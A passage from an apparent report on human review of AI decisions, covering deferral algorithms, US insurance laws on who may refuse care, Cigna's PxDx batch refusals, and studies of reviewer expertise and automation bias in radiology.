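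Defenders of requiring a human decision should therefore admit that it can reduce accuracy. They have a good reply, though. The 80% may be wrong, since the insurer produces the estimate and saves money when the system refuses. A patient can also tell a person something that isn't in the file. These arguments are strong where no outsider has checked the figures, and weaker where independent tests have confirmed them for this kind of case. Either way, a contract with an outside oncologist would help patients more than a physician's signature.

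The AI's answer may also be worse than expected when the oncologist is away. Mozannar and Sontag favoured training the AI and the deferral rule together, so that the AI concentrates on cases where the expert is weak. In their example, there are two groups of cases and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple model fitted to both groups does badly on both, while one that is fitted only to the smaller group and defers the rest does well. Alves and colleagues object that such an AI is weakest on the cases it was supposed to defer. An insurer that trained its system to leave lung cancer to the oncologist could not expect it to be 80% accurate on those cases while she was on holiday. Alves and colleagues therefore train the two parts separately, which seems wise wherever experts may be unavailable.

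### Sharing out a scarce specialist

If the oncologist is better than everyone else at everything, the basic rule sends her every case where her advantage outweighs the burden of asking her. She can't read them all, so the insurer has to choose which ones to send.

A reviewer should get the cases where she improves most on the system's accuracy, which may not be the ones where she is most accurate. Suppose she has time for one of two files. On the first, she is 90% likely to be right and the system 80%. On the second, she is 85% likely to be right and the system 60%. She should take the second file, because she adds 25 percentage points there and only 10 on the first.

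Wu and colleagues proved that when capacity is limited, the best rule subtracts a "shadow price" from each person's expected accuracy. This price reflects how valuable the person's time would be on other cases. If the oncologist's shadow price were 15 points, she would get only the file where she adds 25. Nobody knows the right price beforehand, so their software raises it when someone has received more than their share of cases and lowers it when they have received less.

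One test of software that learns which reviewers are good at which cases used 2,000 medical images from one hospital, with two AI classifiers trained at two other hospitals in place of reviewers. When each classifier had to take half the images, the error rate was about 23% while the software was learning which classifier was better at which images. A benchmark that had already learned from the test images and had no capacity limits had an error rate of 16%. Assigning images based on their content always worked better than assigning them at random. But human reviewers, unlike classifiers, can get tired or resent their workload. The software also received the correct answer right after each decision, which an insurer rarely does.

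Alves and colleagues assign cases in batches, with a limit on how many each reviewer can receive. They tested this method on alerts about possibly fraudulent bank account applications, using nine simulated fraud analysts and one AI model. It reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. In their main scenario, missing a fraud cost about 17 times as much as rejecting an honest applicant, so the method gave more weight to a reviewer's missed frauds than to their total number of mistakes. The gain is respectable, but real analysts might make mistakes that the simulation left out.

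Saketos and colleagues also account for the queue of cases awaiting review. Their rule defers a case only if the expected penalty for an AI error is greater than the penalty for the review plus the extra waiting it causes for later cases. The longer the queue, the less accurate the AI has to be for its answer to stand. In their experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. Their formula implies that, with these penalties, the best policy never defers a question that the AI has more than about a 69% chance of getting right. It would therefore accept all the larger model's unanimous medical answers, although about one in five is wrong. This is sensible if the penalties are right, but for a cancer drug, the penalty for a review would be far less than a quarter of the penalty for a mistake, and the threshold would be much higher.

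### Where routing goes wrong

Many deferral methods require every reviewer's opinion on every training case. With nine reviewers and 1,000 cases, that is 9,000 opinions. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) tries to reduce this number by choosing which experts to ask about which cases. The method of Alves and colleagues needs only one opinion per case, but in their tests it still had about 2,900 past decisions from each analyst. An oncologist who reads 24 files a day would need about six months to produce that many.

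Smaller samples can mislead. If an oncologist gets 27 of 30 test cases right, she scores 90%, but her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 97%. The insurer couldn't be confident that she beats a system that is right 80% of the time, let alone on one rare tumour. Planted errors can supply some of the missing data.

New kinds of case make this worse. If a drug came onto the market last month, neither the system nor the reviewers have a record with it. Saketos and colleagues handle limited evidence by assuming the lowest accuracy that is still plausible. For software expected to handle 1,000 cases, their formula gives an accuracy of about 5% after 3 correct answers out of 3, 74% after 30 out of 30, and 92% after 100 out of 100. Unfamiliar cases therefore go to a person until there is more evidence.

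This caution matters because the software learns the right answer only when it defers. If a lucky early run makes it stop deferring, it gets no more answers that could correct the error. On the medical questions, a version that accepted the agreement score as accurate had 20 to 65 times the excess loss of the best version that learned from experts, where excess loss is measured against a policy with perfect knowledge of the AI's accuracy. But Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, so their software would also learn an oncologist's mistakes as correct answers. Caution about new categories also doesn't help when the software classifies a case with a new mutation as ordinary lung cancer, so the insurer still needs to check a random sample of the cases that the software didn't defer.

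Good specialists also attract too much work. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes how deferral methods often favour a few experts for most cases. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* that clinicians work in shifts and may become less accurate when they are tired. If the oncologist's accuracy falls from 90% to 84% by late afternoon, her net value is 79 and the AI's answer is slightly better. Software that uses her all-day average would keep sending her files. A fixed daily limit on her files is crude but prevents most of this.

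Some cases require knowledge of more than one field. Garicano's hierarchy works best when knowledge can be ranked, so that each level knows everything the level below it knows and more. An oncologist and a kidney specialist can't be ranked this way. In *The Turing Valley*, problems have two dimensions, and a person can solve a problem only if they know enough about both. Two specialists may each be unable to solve a problem alone, even though they know enough between them.

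Suppose the patient's case depends on whether the cheaper drug can work against the tumour and whether her kidneys can tolerate the alternative. Each specialist is 90% likely to be right about their own question and 60% likely to be right about the other's. If these chances are independent, either specialist alone gets both answers right 54% of the time, but they get both right 81% of the time if each answers their own question. If the AI gets both right 65% of the time, choosing the best single decision-maker means keeping the AI's answer, even though the two specialists together would be more accurate.

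### Second opinions and panels

If each specialist answers only their own question, both answers are right 81% of the time. Even after deducting 5 points for each specialist, this scores 71, compared with the AI's 65. Ide and Talamàs call combining partial solutions this way knowledge integration. It requires a way to record a partial answer. The oncologist should be able to write "the cheaper drug won't work, but ask a kidney specialist about the other one", because she would have to guess if the form offered only "approve" and "refuse".

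A panel that votes is much less useful here, because the kidney specialist's vote on the mutation counts as much as the oncologist's. Voting can waste expertise even within one field. Suppose the oncologist and two general physicians, with the accuracies from the earlier table, decide a yes-or-no case for the insurer by majority. If their mistakes are independent, the panel is right exactly 90% of the time, which is no better than the oncologist alone and costs three times as much. If the physicians trained on the same outdated guideline and always make the same mistakes, they outvote her whenever she disagrees, and the panel is right only 75% of the time.

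A second opinion from an equally good specialist is better value. Two oncologists who are each right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, agree in 82% of yes-or-no cases. When they agree, they are right almost 99% of the time. If a third oncologist decides the other 18%, overall accuracy is 97.2%, and the average case needs 2.18 opinions. At 5 points per opinion, the net value is 86.3, barely above the 85 from asking one oncologist. When a wrong decision costs $100,000, the net values are 97 and 89.9, so the insurer should clearly pay for the second opinion.

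Real oncologists read the same journals, so their mistakes overlap and the true gain is smaller. It shrinks further if the second oncologist sees the first one's conclusion before she writes down her own.

Ide and Talamàs show that two agents produce more by trying problems in sequence than by working on the same problem from the start, since the second agent doesn't spend time on problems the first can solve. That argument depends on the first agent's failures being visible. When an error looks like a good answer, disagreement between two people who worked separately may be the only sign of it, so some duplicated work is worthwhile.

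Hospitals already discuss difficult cancers in tumour boards, meetings where oncologists, surgeons, radiologists and pathologists consider a patient together. The specialists can combine their knowledge, and one can notice a question that nobody thought to ask another. But a confident senior member can sway the rest, and a board that meets weekly makes patients wait. For most cases that span two fields, the insurer could ask each specialist for a short written answer to their own question on the same day, and arrange a meeting only if the answers conflict or someone thinks a question is missing.

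## Does a licence or a specialty show that a reviewer is competent?

An insurer that sends the lung cancer file to "an oncologist" is relying on a credential. It can confirm her specialty certificate in a few minutes, but it may have no figures on how often she is right about similar requests. US health-insurance laws also rely on credentials, and they go further than most other laws in specifying who may decide. They mainly restrict who may refuse a request on grounds of *medical necessity*, where the insurer thinks the patient doesn't need the treatment. A clerk may still reject a request because the policy has lapsed.

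### From any doctor to a doctor in the same field

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since the end of June 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually and exercise independent medical judgement. Fox News reports that the director must be a physician licensed in the state, but the act doesn't require any particular specialty. The director also may not rely solely on recommendations from "any other source", which covers software and apparently consultants. If the director is a paediatrician and an oncologist sends him a careful opinion on the lung cancer drug, he can't just adopt it, but has to form his own view of a mutation he may never have studied.

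The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) covers requests for approval before treatment, and most of it took effect on 11 June 2026. It lets any licensed physician refuse a request, as well as other licensed health professionals working within their scope of practice. Scope of practice limits which requests a physiotherapist can refuse, but it barely restricts a dermatologist, because US states license physicians to practise medicine as a whole, while separate boards certify specialties. Software may approve requests, but it can't refuse one on medical grounds without human review.

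Washington insurers must also state in each refusal the credentials, board certifications and specialties of the professional who oversaw it. A patient who learns that a dermatologist oversaw the refusal of her cancer drug has a good reason to appeal. The original version of the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5395* (2025) would also have let the treating doctor discuss the refusal with a reviewer who had experience of the same or a similar service and could overturn it. The legislature left that clause out of the final rules on prior approval.

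California's standard refers to competence, but it is unclear whether physicians have to meet that requirement. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) bars software from refusing, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. It reserves the decision for "a licensed physician or a licensed health care professional competent" to judge the clinical questions in the case. The word "competent" may describe both people or only the second. If only the second, a dermatologist may refuse the lung cancer drug because she is a physician, while a nurse would have to know the field. The repetition of "licensed" supports this reading, but the law's purpose supports the other, since it would be odd to test a nurse's competence and assume a dermatologist's.

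The phrase is older than the AI rules, which Chambers' *Healthcare & AI 2025* (2025) dates to 1 January 2025. For insurers that use such software, SB 1120 added a requirement that the human reviewer consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The law also allows extra time if the insurer needs to consult an expert reviewer, whom it must identify to the patient. A general physician who recognises that the mutation is beyond his expertise therefore has a lawful way to defer the case.

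The federal rule for Medicare Advantage plans, as reproduced by the wound-care software company Intellicure, requires a reviewer with expertise in the field of medicine or health care "appropriate for the services at issue" and knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria. The copy in FindLaw's *Organization determinations*, last updated in January 2025, has the looser phrase "sufficient medical and other expertise", so plans should check the official text. The federal agency that runs Medicare has said the reviewer need not always share the treating doctor's specialty. For example, an internist with long experience of cancer drugs might qualify.

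Georgia is the most demanding about specialty. From 1 January 2027, the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* will forbid AI systems to issue a refusal until a person has conducted a review in which a "clinical peer" participates. The Georgia Office of Commissioner of Insurance's *Certification of Private Review Agents* defines a clinical peer as someone who

- has an unrestricted licence or other legal authorisation,
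- is in active practice in the same or a similar specialty as the treating provider,
- typically manages the disease in question, and
- knows the treatment under review and has experience of providing it.

The oncologist would meet this definition if she still treated patients with lung cancer, and the general physician would not. But Georgia, the state with the highest standard of competence, requires the peer only to *participate*, so the peer may have no authority over the decision. Georgians for Healthy Future's *Strengthening Utilization Review for Medical Necessity* explains that an insurer may refuse care after a discussion with the peer, and it supports a separate bill that would require the peer's agreement. SB 444 forbids AI to supersede the peer's judgement, but it doesn't forbid a claims manager to.

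| Law | In force | Clerk | General physician | Practising lung oncologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona HB 2175 | End of June 2026 | No | Yes, as medical director | Yes, as medical director |
| Washington SB 5395 | 11 June 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 1120 | 1 January 2025 | No | Depends on how courts read "competent" | Yes |
| Medicare Advantage rule | 2024 | No | Only with appropriate expertise | Yes |
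| Georgia SB 444 | 1 January 2027 | Perhaps, if a clinical peer takes part | Perhaps, if a clinical peer takes part | Qualifies as the clinical peer |

*Who may refuse the lung cancer drug on medical grounds when an insurer uses AI*

California has also extended its reliance on licences to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) requires them to take reasonable steps so that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI output informs a patient's care. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), which paraphrases it as ensuring that the provider exercises such judgement. The statute requires less than that, because a doctor who accepts every suggestion within five seconds still has the ability to do otherwise.

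AB 1979 is stricter about people without a licence. A clinic may not use AI to direct or guide them in work that legally requires one, so it can't have a clerk do a doctor's work with the help of a good program. The act doesn't govern insurers' refusals. According to Holland & Knight, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed another bill, AB 2575, that would have protected health workers from retaliation for following or rejecting an AI system's output.

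### Why lawmakers use credentials

Regulators can check a credential before anyone makes a decision. An inspector can look up whether a reviewer is an oncologist, but needs a set of cases with known answers to test whether she reviews well. Credentials are also harder for the insurer to manipulate. If the law required only "suitable" reviewers, the insurer, which saves money when reviewers refuse claims, would decide who was suitable.

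A specialty certificate also shows that someone else examined the holder. In the United States, an oncologist typically trains in internal medicine for three years and in oncology for at least two more before she takes the certifying exam. A certified oncologist may still not recognise the mutation in the patient's tumour, but she is much more likely to recognise it than a doctor picked at random.

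Finally, licensing boards can take away a doctor's licence, and an insurer that promises bonuses for refusals can't give it back. It is less certain that a board will discipline a doctor for insurance work. In 1997 an Arizona appeals court held that the state's medical board had jurisdiction over an insurer's medical director who had refused to approve gallbladder surgery. The Arizona House of Representatives described a provision in an earlier version of the state's new law that would have made it unprofessional conduct to refuse a claim without individual review, but the enacted text doesn't contain it. AB 1979 does put violations by physicians under the medical boards.

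Supporters of these laws also appeal to professional ethics. Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026) quotes the sponsor, Senator Tina Orwall, who said that only physicians should be able to refuse care because they have taken an oath to do no harm, though her law also lets other licensed professionals refuse it. An oath may help by making a doctor more reluctant to harm a patient, but it doesn't give the doctor the knowledge to judge whether the cheaper drug will work.

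### What credentials leave out

A certificate shows what its holder knew on the day of the exam. An oncologist who passed in 2000 took the exam four years before researchers showed that mutations in the EGFR gene predict how some lung tumours respond to certain drugs. She has probably kept up, since her patients give her a reason to and boards now expect most specialists to renew their certificates, but the insurer can't tell this from the original certificate.

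Specialty certificates are also weak evidence of system competence. The oncologist's exam didn't cover the insurer's software or its tendency to skip scanned letters. None of the five insurance laws in the table expressly requires the reviewer to learn how the AI system works. California and Washington require insurers to review the software's performance periodically, but they don't require anyone to tell the reviewer the results.

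Rules based on credentials also exclude people who could do the work. An oncology pharmacist may know more than most oncologists about whether a patient's kidneys can tolerate a drug. A laboratory geneticist may understand the patient's mutation best, but without a clinical licence she can only advise. Georgia's requirement of active practice would exclude an excellent oncologist who retired last year but admit a mediocre one who still sees patients.

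The narrower the credential, the fewer people have it. Lung specialists who review insurance files have less time for patients, and in a rare disease the only available peer may be the treating doctor's colleague or rival. One federal rule on Medicare's quality reviewers allows for such shortages. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, medical officers in some Pacific territories may judge care that their peers ordered, but not care that fully licensed doctors ordered. Under the same rule, physicians review diagnostic questions and people trained in coding review technical coding issues. Dividing questions this way is a better way to save specialists' time than lowering the standard for every question, because a coding dispute doesn't need a doctor.

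### Should the reviewer share the treating doctor's specialty?

Doctors' organisations generally want a reviewer from the same specialty. When an insurer refuses a treatment, the treating doctor can often ask for a "peer-to-peer" call with the insurer's doctor. In the American Medical Association's annual surveys of 1,000 practising physicians, only about one in six has said that the insurer's "peer" often or always had the right qualifications. The District of Columbia requires the reviewing physician to have the same or a similar specialty as those who typically manage the disease or provide the service, and to be a paediatric specialist if the patient is a child.

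The survey records the opinions of people whose requests insurers had refused, so it isn't a neutral measure. Medical associations also have an interest in laws that reserve work for doctors. The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, according to the California State Senate, and Washington's medical association helped develop that state's law (WSMA, 2026). Still, the complaint is plausible, because a general physician who has never prescribed the costly drug has little to contribute to a conversation about it.

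Insurers usually reply that a same-specialty rule adds cost and delay. They argue that a trained physician can apply a published guideline and consult a specialist about the rare case that doesn't fit. If a guideline lists a drug as effective only in tumours with a certain mutation and the report shows no such mutation, a general physician can reach the right answer. The argument fails when the physician doesn't realise that the guideline has an exception or that the patient falls under it.

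Insurers also worry that specialists will approve whatever their own specialty offers, and there is some evidence for this. *Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists for treatment of clinically localized prostate cancer* (Fowler, McNaughton Collins and colleagues, 2000) reports a survey of 504 urologists and 559 radiation oncologists. For a common kind of patient, 93% of the urologists, who perform the surgery, preferred surgery, while 72% of the radiation oncologists thought that surgery and external radiotherapy were equally good. The survey did not examine reviews of real requests, but a urologist who reviews another urologist's request for surgery will probably share that colleague's assumptions, as will a radiation oncologist who reviews a request for radiotherapy.

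The best rule therefore depends on the question. A lung oncologist should decide whether the mutation makes the cheaper drug useless, because people outside her field may not know. If the dispute is about which of two specialties offers the better treatment, the insurer should ask someone from each. Requiring a same-specialty reviewer for every refusal would take up scarce experts' time on cases that a general physician, or even a clerk, could settle.

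### Do certified doctors get better results?

*Specialty board certification and clinical outcomes* (Sharp, Bashook and colleagues, 2002) reviewed 33 findings from earlier research. Certification was associated with better patient outcomes in 16 of them, worse outcomes in 3, and neither in 14. Many of the underlying studies were poorly designed, so these counts are only a rough guide.

In a stronger study, *Certifying examination performance and patient outcomes following acute myocardial infarction*, Norcini, Lipner and Kimball (2002) used Pennsylvania hospital records of heart attack patients. After they adjusted for differences between patients and hospitals, certification was associated with 19% lower mortality. However, patients were not randomly assigned to doctors, and certified doctors may have differed in ways the records didn't capture.

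Scores on the exam seem to matter among certified doctors too. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) studied 455,120 hospital stays of Medicare patients under 6,898 recently trained hospital doctors. Patients whose doctors had scored in the top quarter on the internal medicine exam were about 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients whose doctors had scored in the bottom quarter. The absolute difference was small, because few patients die that soon. The result suggests that doctors with the same certificate differ in ability, and laws that require only certification don't account for that difference.

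The evidence on renewing certificates is weaker. The American Board of Internal Medicine stopped issuing lifelong certificates in 1990, so researchers could compare doctors certified just before and just after the change. Another study by Gray and colleagues (2014) found no difference in hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented, although costs grew about 2.5% less among patients whose doctors had to renew. Hayes, Jackson and colleagues (2014) compared 105 internists who treated 68,213 patients at four hospitals for US veterans. On ten measures of care, doctors with lifelong certificates did about as well as those who had to renew. Several researchers behind the favourable studies worked for the board, which runs the exams and charges for them, so their data should be treated with caution but not ignored.

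All of these studies measured how doctors treat patients, whereas a reviewer reads a file alongside a machine's recommendation and never meets the patient. Medical knowledge should help in both jobs, so the studies give some support for choosing an oncologist over a clerk. But they don't measure how many of an AI system's errors a doctor catches (d in the earlier calculation) or how many correct outputs she overturns (f). No certificate shows whether the errors she catches outweigh her mistaken overrides. The mammogram experiment is closer to the reviewer's task, and in it wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists.

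### Does licensing raise quality?

Economists have studied licensing in many occupations, and most of their results are discouraging. *Occupational Licensing*, a 2015 White House report, reviewed 12 studies of whether stricter licensing improved quality, and only 2 showed an improvement.

Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training, and their work overlaps with doctors'. Some US states let them treat patients and prescribe drugs independently, while others require a doctor's involvement. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) compared states as these rules changed. Stricter rules raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3% to 16%, with no clear effect on infant mortality. This supports the objection that credentials can shut out capable people.

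Licensing has sometimes saved lives. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) examines US midwifery laws from 1900 to 1940, which states and cities introduced at different times. Requiring midwives to have a licence reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%. Many midwives of that period had little formal training, so a basic requirement could remove dangerous ignorance. Licensing probably helps more when it sets a minimum where there was none than when it raises an already high standard.

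This gives mild support to laws that keep clerks from refusing cancer drugs, and less to laws that demand ever narrower specialties. The comparison with reviewers isn't exact, though. Families can ask friends to recommend a nurse practitioner and switch if they dislike theirs, but a patient can't choose the insurer's reviewer and rarely knows the reviewer's record, so she depends more on the standard the law sets.

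### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Licensed doctors at the US insurer Cigna had full authority over claim refusals, but reportedly signed them without reading the patients' files. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described the system, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), in their March 2023 report *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*.

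1. After a patient had a test or procedure, the software compared its code with the diagnosis code on the claim.
2. If Cigna's list didn't accept the test for that diagnosis, the software marked the claim for refusal on medical grounds.
3. A company doctor signed off such refusals in batches, usually without opening a patient's file.

Internal documents reportedly showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work in total. One medical director refused about 121,000 claims. If she worked 40 days in those two months, she refused about 3,000 a day, which would have taken about an hour a day at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that refusing fifty claims took ten seconds.

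One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, was himself a doctor. Cigna refused to pay about $350 for a vitamin D blood test. His own doctor had ordered it because she suspected a deficiency, which the test confirmed. He appealed, and an outside reviewer eventually found the test medically necessary. When Cigna considered adding another test to the list, it reportedly expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

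Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple software for matching codes and didn't use AI, that it covered only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that most of the claims it checked were paid automatically. The company also said that the process didn't deny anyone care, because the patients had already had their tests.

Part of this defence is fair. Patients who have already had their tests can't die while waiting for approval, and a doctor adds nothing by comparing two codes that a computer has already compared. But the doctor's signature also adds nothing unless the doctor reads the file, because a patient may need a test for a reason that appears there and not in the diagnosis code. In the meantime, the patient may have to pay the bill. In 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit over PxDx proceed, so the courts have yet to settle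 the policyholders' claims.

A stricter specialty rule wouldn't have helped, because even an oncologist can't read a pathology report in 1.2 seconds. These doctors also didn't need permission to disagree, whereas clinicians under nH Predict allegedly did. California's list of what a reviewer must consider is more useful here. It covers claims both before and after treatment, and it applies to any "algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer couldn't avoid it by showing that its system wasn't AI. Arizona's requirement of individual review also covers claims after treatment, but Washington's rule on who may refuse applies only to requests for prior approval.

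Such rules also change which refusals save an insurer money. Suppose a proper review costs $100 and the doctor upholds nine refusals in ten. The insurer loses money by reviewing any claim below about $111, because it saves the price of the claim only nine times in ten. If a doctor who earns $200 an hour signs a refusal in 1.2 seconds, the signature costs about seven cents, and refusing even a $10 test is profitable. An insurer that had to pay for real reviews would probably accept most cheap claims and keep its doctors for the expensive ones. To enforce real reviews, a regulator would need to see how long reviewers spend on each file and which records they open, as well as their licences.

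## Does experience make people better at catching AI errors?

An oncologist who has treated lung cancer for twenty years knows things that no exam covers, such as how a pathology report tends to read when the laboratory was unsure of its result. She has also seen more unusual patients, so she is more likely to recognise one that an AI system has handled as routine. She may also find it easier to disagree with the system, because she has often been right when others were wrong.

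Experienced people can sometimes recognise a problem before they can explain it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew, but researchers who questioned them about particular babies found a range of cues. Some weren't yet in the medical literature, so a newly qualified nurse could not have looked them up, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

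### When practice produces skill

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that professionals' intuitions are often flawed, while Gary Klein studied people, such as fire commanders, whose intuitions are often excellent. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert, but agreed that skill depends on two conditions.

1. The environment must be regular, so that reliable signs indicate what is going on or what will happen next.
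2. The person must have had the chance to learn those signs, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Without both, experience can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them, so the cases that followed seemed to confirm his predictions.

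In a 1992 review, the psychologist James Shanteau found real expertise among test pilots, livestock judges and insurance analysts, but poor performance among experienced court judges, personnel selectors and college admissions officers. Doctors, nurses and auditors were on both lists because they are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Courts and employers now ask judges and personnel selectors to review AI output, and long experience in those jobs is a weak qualification for doing so.

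Review jobs differ in how well they meet the two conditions.

| Review job | Are there reliable signs of an error? | Does the reviewer soon learn whether she was right? |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk who checks names and policy dates | Yes | Yes, she can look up the answer |
| Radiologist who checks AI readings of head scans | Mostly | Often, from later scans or the patient's condition |
| Bank analyst who checks fraud alerts | Partly, since fraudsters change their methods | Eventually for accounts she approves, rarely for those she rejects |
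| Manager who checks AI scores of job interviews | Few | Only for the people she hires, and after months |
| Oncologist who checks refusals of cancer drugs | Mostly | Rarely, unless the patient appeals |

The oncologist's skill comes from treating patients, because she sees within a few months whether a drug she prescribed has shrunk the tumour. When she confirms a refusal for the insurer, she usually hears nothing more. Most patients don't appeal, so she could easily take their silence as proof that she was right. An insurer should therefore give more weight to her years in the clinic than to her years of reviewing files, unless it tells reviewers what happened to the patients.

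A reviewer can also learn where an AI system tends to fail, as long as it keeps failing in the same way. A clerk who has noticed that the system skips scanned letters can treat a scanned letter as a reliable sign of an error. If an update fixes that fault and introduces another, her knowledge is out of date, and she may not find out for some time.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

The mammogram experiment mentioned earlier, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), directly tested the effect of experience. The 27 radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

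| Radiologists | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Share of wrong suggestions above which their review helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

The first two columns of percentages come from the experiment, and the last is calculated with the earlier formula for errors prevented. A radiologist who is right despite a wrong suggestion has corrected an error (d), and one who is wrong despite a correct suggestion has created one (f).

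The very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as large a share of the AI's errors as the beginners did. They had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA, a society of radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that the beginners were less confident in their own ratings, which may be part of the reason they accepted more of the errors. But even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI was wrong. If all mistakes counted equally, they would have improved on the system only if it was wrong more than 28% of the time, and few hospitals would buy a system with that error rate.

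That calculation is a little unfair to the radiologists, because competent readers often differ by one category without affecting the patient's treatment. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the radiologists were also responding to simulated suggestions, so the figures can't be applied directly to a working product.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern in a smaller study of brain scans. Nine readers examined 20 cases with and without AI. In some cases, the AI falsely flagged an aneurysm, a weak, bulging place in an artery. Inexperienced readers called these cases unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Nine readers are too few to separate the effect of experience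 from differences between individuals.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. All of them reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Six of the suggestions were accurate and two were not. Human experts had written all of the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that an AI system had written them. The radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as worse than the human advice, but were no less likely to be misled by it.

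The radiologists did slightly better than the other physicians on the two misleading cases. About 28% of the radiologists got both wrong, compared with 42% of the other physicians. About 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the others got both right. These figures imply that the radiologists diagnosed about half of the misleading cases correctly and the other physicians about 38%.

Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who failed both cases "susceptible", and found that nothing they measured, including years of experience, predicted which doctors these were. With only two cases per doctor, failing both may have been mostly chance. If every radiologist had had an even chance on each case, 25% would have failed both and 25% would have passed both, which is close to what happened. Identifying gullible reviewers would require giving each of them far more than two wrong suggestions.

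### Why experience may not predict who gains from AI

A larger study by Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, seems to contradict the mammogram experiment. It compared how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions for 15 conditions. The radiologists gave each condition a probability from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far each answer was from the truth. With AI, some radiologists' average error fell by as much as 1.4 points, and others' rose by as much as 1.3. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would gain.

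Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues measured how often a radiologist is right when the AI is wrong. Yu and colleagues measured how much a radiologist gains from the AI on average, and their AI was rarely far off. Its prediction was within 20 points of the truth in 176,130 readings and off by more than 80 in only 371. In those 371, having the AI increased the radiologists' error by about 17 points.

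If a very wrong prediction added 30 points to a beginner's error but only 10 to a veteran's, and such predictions made up 0.2% of readings, the veteran's average error would fall by only 0.04 points relative to the beginner's. That is too small to notice among radiologists whose gains and losses differ by up to 2.7 points. Veterans may also gain less from good advice because they need it less, which would cancel out some of their advantage.

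The groups also differed. Yu and colleagues split their radiologists at the median of six years' experience, so someone with seven years counted as experienced. Perhaps few of those they counted as experienced resembled the veterans in the mammogram experiment.

The mammogram result matters more for choosing a reviewer when the AI's errors are rare but very harmful, as with a wrongly refused cancer drug. A hospital deciding which doctors should use the AI will learn more from the chest X-ray result. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring each radiologist's response to the AI on realistic cases before deciding. They also found that radiologists who did better without AI generally did better with it, so a test of unaided skill helps predict who will perform well with AI, though not who will improve.

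Other research suggests that beginners gain most from AI. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* reports this across studies of broken bones. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found it in several of the 13 studies with usable data on individual readers, though many of those studies had only one reader at some level of experience. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* argues that junior doctors benefit most from correct alerts and are also harmed most by wrong ones. A hospital could therefore see its junior doctors' average accuracy rise and conclude that they were ready to supervise the AI, even though they still missed most of its errors.

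Very good mammogram readers can also do worse with a computer's help. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* describes a reanalysis, by Povyakalo and colleagues, of data from 50 professionals who read 180 mammograms with and without an older kind of detection software. The software slightly helped the 44 weaker readers find the easier cancers. But when the six best readers used it, the share of difficult cancers they found fell by 14.5 percentage points. That loss is large enough to be worrying, although the sample was small, with only six readers and 15 difficult cancers.

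### Confidence to disagree

Experienced people disagree with AI systems more often, which helps only if they do so when the AI is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with people who had no tutoring experience as they made teaching decisions with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The novices followed wrong suggestions more often, but the tutors sometimes rejected correct ones, and the novices were more accurate overall. In most conditions, people working with the AI did worse than the AI would have done alone.

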